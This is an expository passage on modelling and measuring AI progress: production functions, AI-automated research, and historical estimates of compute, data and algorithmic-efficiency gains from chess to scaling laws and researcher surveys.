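Here Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and q is productivity. The exponents come from the budgets of American research organizations, which spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. Under standard assumptions about competitive markets, that share equals the exponent on labor.

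Computing power doubles about every two years, which is half a doubling a year. Because K is raised to the power of 0.2, it contributes only a fifth of that, or a tenth of a doubling a year, so output doubles every ten years if L and q stay constant. Papers and patents also doubled about every ten years over the long run. But if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, the formula gives about seven and a half years, so the close match depends on labor growing slowly.

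Results on machine learning benchmarks grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their estimate of K left out a rise in AI's share of all computing. If the computing power available to AI researchers doubled every six months, as the computing power used to train leading models did between 2010 and 2022, output would double every 2.5 years. That fits the benchmarks but, as they acknowledge, no longer fits the number of papers.

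Because the exponents were set from payrolls, without looking at the progress data, this is a more demanding test than ordinary curve-fitting. The formula explained 66% to 93% of the variation in the different measures, but almost any two quantities that grow steadily for decades will match about that well. The formula also has no separate term for training data, which Brundage and Benthall both considered a limit on progress.

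### AI as a source of research effort

Douglas and Verstyuk assume that computers produce nothing unless people operate them. Once AI systems can do research tasks on their own, a laboratory can convert computing power into labor by running more copies of them.

If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that make up L, and the amount of work it does grows with K, compute's exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.4 because a quarter of labor's 0.8 is added to it. With computing power still doubling every two years, output doubles every five years instead of ten. If AI takes over every task, the exponent is 1 and output doubles every two years. These figures exclude any improvement in the AI itself, which would add the feedback in Solomonoff's model.

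Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 to track how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how laboratories allocate their compute. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is the word reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), and it doesn't mean that Claude replaced 26% of the researchers, since people supervised the work. Anthropic's own models also supplied the ratings. Using 0.26 instead of a quarter for the share in the formula would therefore be a guess.

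In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that delegating work to AI was already speeding up the company's AI development, though no system could yet design its own successor. According to *The State of AI*, the median estimate in a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, half the headline figure for code. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, quadrupling effective labor with the same compute multiplies research output by 4^0.8, or about 3. The real effect would be smaller if experiments are the limit, because extra researchers don't supply extra computers to run them on. People's estimates of their own output are also weak evidence.

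There is better evidence on one narrow skill, choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This skill is an important part of research, but Anthropic also reported that choosing goals is a substantial weakness.

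Speeding up one part of the work makes the others the bottleneck. This is *Amdahl's law*, which The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* mentions in describing how human code review became the limit at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for reviewing it and deciding what to do next. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The production function above gives a more optimistic estimate because it assumes a laboratory can make up for scarce reviewers with more of everything else.

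Feedback through hardware faces longer delays than feedback through software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats better software, better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops. An AI laboratory can use a better algorithm within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Solomonoff's equations contain only a hardware loop and assume it has no delay.

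Outside analysts doubt that the available figures can show how strong the feedback is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) argues that the share of work Claude leads does not test whether AI will surpass human researchers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in its January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of that evidence came from what companies chose to publish.

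Giving outsiders access has only partly solved this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Other outsiders therefore can't check the evidence for the most important new term in these models. Much of the internal evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

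### From inputs to usefulness

A model of AI progress can have the right inputs and still predict the wrong output. Compute predicts scores on a fixed test quite well, because researchers can hold the test constant and vary the compute, but usefulness depends on far more than compute. Douglas and Verstyuk's measures show how much the choice of output matters. With much the same inputs, the number of papers doubled every ten years and benchmark performance doubled every three, and neither measures how valuable AI is to people.

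Part of the gap between benchmark scores and practical value is predictable. If a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of jobs, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. An employer would therefore find the system of little use for years and then quickly valuable, even if its score on a benchmark of single steps rose steadily from 90% to 99%. A model of progress can allow for this if someone measures how many steps jobs have and how often mistakes are recoverable.

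Other parts of the gap don't follow from scores, such as whether a company's data are in a usable form, who is liable for a mistake, and whether customers accept a machine. Brundage's demand variables cover many of these factors, but none of the equations from Solomonoff to Douglas and Verstyuk contains a term for them. The equations are therefore better suited to forecasting what AI systems will be able to do on tests than how much of the world's work they will take over. Even the two models that led Epoch AI's composite index in late 2026 fell short of its standard for employees.

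## Early measurements of compute, data and algorithmic gains

A forecaster using a production function for AI needs to know how fast hardware, data and algorithms have improved and how much each has contributed to results. In the 2010s researchers began estimating these quantities, starting with fields that kept good records, such as computer chess.

### Hardware and software in chess

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. MIRI (2013), the research institute that published the report, defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware.

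The cleanest way to measure software gains is to run old and new programs on the same computer. One chess rating list does this, and it rated the leading program of early 2013 about 250 Elo points above the best program of 2006, a gain due entirely to better software. Most records, however, come from competitions in which the programs and the computers improved together. For these, Grace estimated how much of the gain came from better hardware and attributed the rest to software.

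The best chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. To find hardware's part in that, Grace needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast, and the sources disagreed:

- In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of one program against each other that differed only in how deeply they could search. Each extra level of search was worth about 200 points for programs rated below 2,000. An extra level takes a computer about six times as fast, so a doubling was worth about 77 points. Above 2,000 it was worth less.
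- Chess programmers on internet forums put the value at 60 points.
- In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the speed, four times as many processor cores and a newer kind of operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. After subtracting the likely effects of the cores and the operating system, Grace had between 0 and 30 points left for the doubling in speed.

The split depends heavily on which figure is right. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, so a decade brings five doublings and 500 points of progress:

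| Points per doubling | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Software's gain relative to hardware's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 350 | 233% |
| 50 | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| 60 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 77 | 385 | 115 | 30% |

Grace called the estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

The evidence for Go was more direct because programmers had varied how many simulated games a program could play before each move. Doubling that number added about 100 points in the middle of the range, and each further doubling added less. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of Go handicaps) a year, and hardware again seemed to explain about half of that gain.

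Hardware and software also contributed about equally in the physics simulations. Grace concluded that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in many of these fields, and that progress was fairly smooth over periods of several years.

### Why Grace called the estimates optimistic

Grace advised readers to treat many of these figures as optimistic, because people notice problems on which progress is fast, and some choose such problems to support an argument. The physics figures, for example, came from a report that seemed intended to win support for large simulation projects.

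The choice of problems can greatly affect measured progress, as in Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In competitions held between 2007 and 2011, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. A researcher also compiled a list of problems in retrospect to illustrate the field's progress, and one of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Faster computers may explain a little of this larger gain, since it is unclear what hardware was used, but the choice of problem probably explains much more.

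Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than the ones people care about. Developers can easily track a speech recognizer's error rate on a standard set of recordings, and they work to lower it. The range of accents and noisy rooms the recognizer can handle is harder to measure and may improve more slowly.

Grace found that many machine learning systems seemed to be making steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. AI Impacts, a research group where Grace works, later pointed out that machine learning had progressed faster by 2017 than these records showed.

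### Error as a power law in data

Grace's report also included two studies of speech transcription in which the error rate fell by a constant number of percentage points each time the training data doubled. The speech researcher Roger Moore's extrapolations suggested that such systems would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to make no errors. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because it would eventually put the error rate below zero.

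In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found a relationship that avoids this problem. They trained neural networks on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = α · m^(−β)

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β sets how quickly more data helps. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line.

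Suppose a spam filter trained on 1,000 messages has a 10% error rate and β is 0.25. Halving the error rate then takes 16 times as much data, because 16^0.25 is 2. The error rate reaches 5% with 16,000 messages, 2.5% with 256,000 and 1.25% with about 4 million. The filter's maker could estimate β from small datasets. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8.4% when the data grow from 1,000 messages to 2,000, then β is 0.25, and a million messages should bring it down to about 1.8%.

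The law holds only within limits. With very few examples, a network does little better than guessing. With a great many, its error approaches a floor that more data can't lower, for example because some of the labels are wrong. Between these limits, developers can estimate how far the error will fall with more data before they pay for that data. But the formula describes a single method, and a better method can have a different α or β.

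### Counting compute

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured a third input, the compute used to train a single system. OpenAI published their analysis, usually known as "AI and Compute", as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and for which there was enough information to estimate it.

They had two ways of estimating compute, which they could check against each other. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, shows how both work:

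1. **Count the operations.** AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image, and each step counts as two operations. Training also involves working backward through the network to adjust it, which roughly triples the total. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to nearly 5 × 10^17 operations.
2. **Count the chip time.** AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second. Assuming that the chips achieved a third of their rated speed, the total is again about 5 × 10^17.

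Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero in late 2017, or about 18 doublings. They first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later as 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes their comparison with Moore's law, whose 18-month doubling time would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

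Errors in the individual estimates barely affect this result. The doubling time would be about 3.7 months if the 300,000 figure were too high by a factor of three, and about 3.1 months if it were too low by the same factor.

The choice of systems matters more, because the analysis follows only the largest runs. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations per second for a day). A search for better network designs that OpenAI also listed used between 22 and 31, roughly 250 to 350 times as much. The trend therefore tracks how much compute the biggest projects could use rather than how much an important discovery requires.

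OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Faster chips account for only a small part of the growth since then, and most came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

### Whether spending could keep up

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned within two months whether growth this fast could last, since spending would have to keep pace. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If compute grows tenfold a year while its price halves every two years, spending has to grow about sevenfold a year. Starting from $5 million in 2018, it would pass $1 trillion in 2024.

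OpenAI also expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years. *On AI and Compute* suggests that AI systems might pass the human brain's computing power before the trend ended. It describes a milestone of Carey's, at which a project uses as much compute as running a brain for 18 years. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which is one of many estimates, that is about 6 × 10^23 operations. AlphaGo Zero had used roughly a quarter of that, so the trend would reach the milestone after two more doublings, or about seven months.

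The critics were right about the pace. The six-month doubling time that Douglas and Verstyuk cite for 2010 to 2022 comes from a later analysis of milestone systems, which also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose compute doubled every ten months. Over five years, the three rates give very different results:

| Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
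| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | About 200,000-fold |
| 6 months (milestone systems) | About 1,000-fold |
| 10 months (very large models) | 64-fold |

Part of the difference comes from which systems each analysis counted. Compute also kept growing. If the price of compute halves every two years, even a doubling of compute every six months requires spending to nearly triple each year. In November 2025, Ho and colleagues still described a slowdown in compute growth as a possibility.

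### Compute needed for a fixed score

The compute trend shows how much calculation went into a result but not how well researchers used it. To address this, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and another OpenAI researcher, Tom Brown, held performance constant and measured how the compute needed to reach it fell over time. The paper cites Grace's report, in which she had used the same approach where she could, comparing old and new programs on the same hardware.

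"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared how much compute networks needed to match AlexNet, which included the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly with publicly available code, and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over those seven years. Counted in doublings, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware, whereas Grace had found that they contributed 50% to 100% as much.

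A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes through the images or by doing less work on each pass:

| Network | Fewer passes | Less work per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet did more work per pass than AlexNet but needed so few passes that it still came out ahead.

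The 44-fold figure depends on how the gain was measured. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks adjusted their learning rate during training, which often raised the measured savings by a factor of two to four. For a higher accuracy target, efficiency doubled every 17 months, so the rate doesn't seem to depend much on the target.

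Other tasks improved faster. By 2017, matching a 2014 translation system took 61 times less compute. For Go, AlphaZero needed about eight times less compute than AlphaGo Zero had a year earlier, though that gain came from one group over a short period.

Measuring compute in operations also leaves out savings from cheaper chips and cloud services. The dollar cost of reaching a set accuracy on DAWNBench fell by a factor of 184, while the operations needed for about the same accuracy fell by a factor of 10.

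### Scaling laws and effective compute

A fixed target can be set only after some system has reached it, so the method misses the progress that first made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown suspected that most progress was of this kind. They guessed that scaling up DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used, which would make the experiment too expensive to run.

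Researchers can estimate such costs with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the errors of language models fall as a power law in compute, as Hestness and colleagues had found for data. The two findings are closely linked, because training a larger model on more text takes more compute.

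Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts an old method's error rate by a tenth. If the old method has a 20% error rate and a new method has a 16.2% error rate with the same compute, the old method would need 100 times as much compute to match the new one, since 20% × 0.9 × 0.9 is 16.2%. By this estimate, the new method is 100 times as efficient. Nobody has trained the old method at that scale, so the estimate depends on the assumption that its error rate would keep falling at the same pace.

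Hernandez and Brown defined *effective compute* as the amount of computation a project uses multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. A team in 2012 would have needed about that much more compute to match the systems of 2018 with its own methods.

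Algorithms supply about a fifth of the doublings in that product. But most of the growth in compute came from spending and from using more chips together, and better chips alone contributed less than algorithms did. Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative. It applies the efficiency gains of one image classifier to projects such as AlphaZero, where they thought the true gains were probably larger.

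### Estimates from 2025

Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also used their capability scores to estimate algorithmic progress. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is the value of additional compute and b is the quality of the method.

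The difficulty is finding k, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at families of models that Meta had trained in different sizes with the same recipe. Within a family, only compute should explain why one model is more capable than another. They could then calculate b for the leading models and see how fast it rose:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
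|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. This is much faster than the rate for image classifiers in the 2010s, but the evidence is limited because the three families have only four models each. Ho and colleagues were also suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. b counts better data as algorithmic progress, because a recipe includes the training data.

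This is the same kind of calculation that Grace made for chess. Both estimate the gain from extra compute, subtract it from the total gain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. They also share a weakness, since a lower estimate of the gain from doubling compute makes the estimated gain from algorithms larger.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year on this scale, and better methods account for roughly 0.3 of that. With the average k of 0.168, the remaining 0.25 would correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, or doubling roughly every six months. Effective compute would then be growing about 26-fold a year, compared with about 14-fold a year between 2012 and 2018. The two figures come from different tasks and methods, so they are only weak evidence of a speedup.

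### Why a clean split may not exist

All these estimates assume that the contributions of hardware and algorithms can be separated. In an invented example, a system scores 40 with an old algorithm on an old computer. Replacing either one alone raises the score to 50, and replacing both raises it to 80. Whichever is replaced first adds 10 points, and the second adds 30. The algorithm's share of the total gain is therefore 25% if it is replaced first and 75% if it is replaced second.

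AlexNet is a real example of this. Its error rate on ImageNet was about 15%, compared with 25% for its competitors. In an email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that the method was an old one with a few tricks, and credited the success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". That implementation let the team train a network in about a week and spend eight months trying out improvements. The chips made the old method work, but only once somebody had written software to exploit them. The improvements came from experiments that the team could not have run on slower machines, one of the links between hardware and software that Brundage described.

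Compute can also show up as algorithmic progress. Much of the efficiency of EfficientNet, the network that achieved the 44-fold saving, came from an automated search of possible designs. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, so the compute used in the search appears in their results as a better algorithm.

Even improvements in software are hard to separate from each other. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train ShuffleNet without batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, and the network didn't learn at all. Some or all of ShuffleNet's gain would disappear without the technique, so crediting each component with the gain lost by removing it would give a total of more than 100%.

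Splitting progress into gains from compute, data and algorithms is still useful for some questions. A laboratory deciding whether to buy more chips can use a scaling law to predict what they would add to its present methods. It is harder to say how much of the last decade's progress was due to chips, because the answer depends on which algorithms people would have discovered without them.

### What researchers thought each input was worth

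Surveys have put that question to researchers directly. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report on a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of 1,634 researchers invited, 352 responded. Some of them had to imagine that one input had been about half as large over the previous decade and estimate how much less progress AI would have made. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers:

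| Change to the past decade | Median loss of progress | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The answer on researcher effort implies diminishing returns. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power, a 30% loss of progress when effort halves corresponds to a power of about 0.5. Douglas and Verstyuk used a power of 0.8, based on research payrolls, which would mean a loss of about 43%.

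The answers also make more sense if researchers think of the inputs as multiplying, so that each one limits what the others can achieve, than if they think of them as separate contributions that add up. If hardware, data and algorithms each supplied their own share of progress, and halving an input halved its share, the three losses would add up to 50%, but the median losses add up to 140%. If the inputs multiply, halving all three would leave 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, of the progress.

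*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the question in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Cheaper computing now ranked first, while algorithms, which had tied for first in 2016, ranked lowest, along with researcher effort. The decade respondents were asked about now included the rise of large language models, which may explain the change. Respondents still thought that every input had mattered substantially, which Grace and colleagues saw as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

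Individual answers varied widely. A surprising number of respondents said that halving an input would have made no difference, or that it would have prevented all progress. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of them had misunderstood the question.
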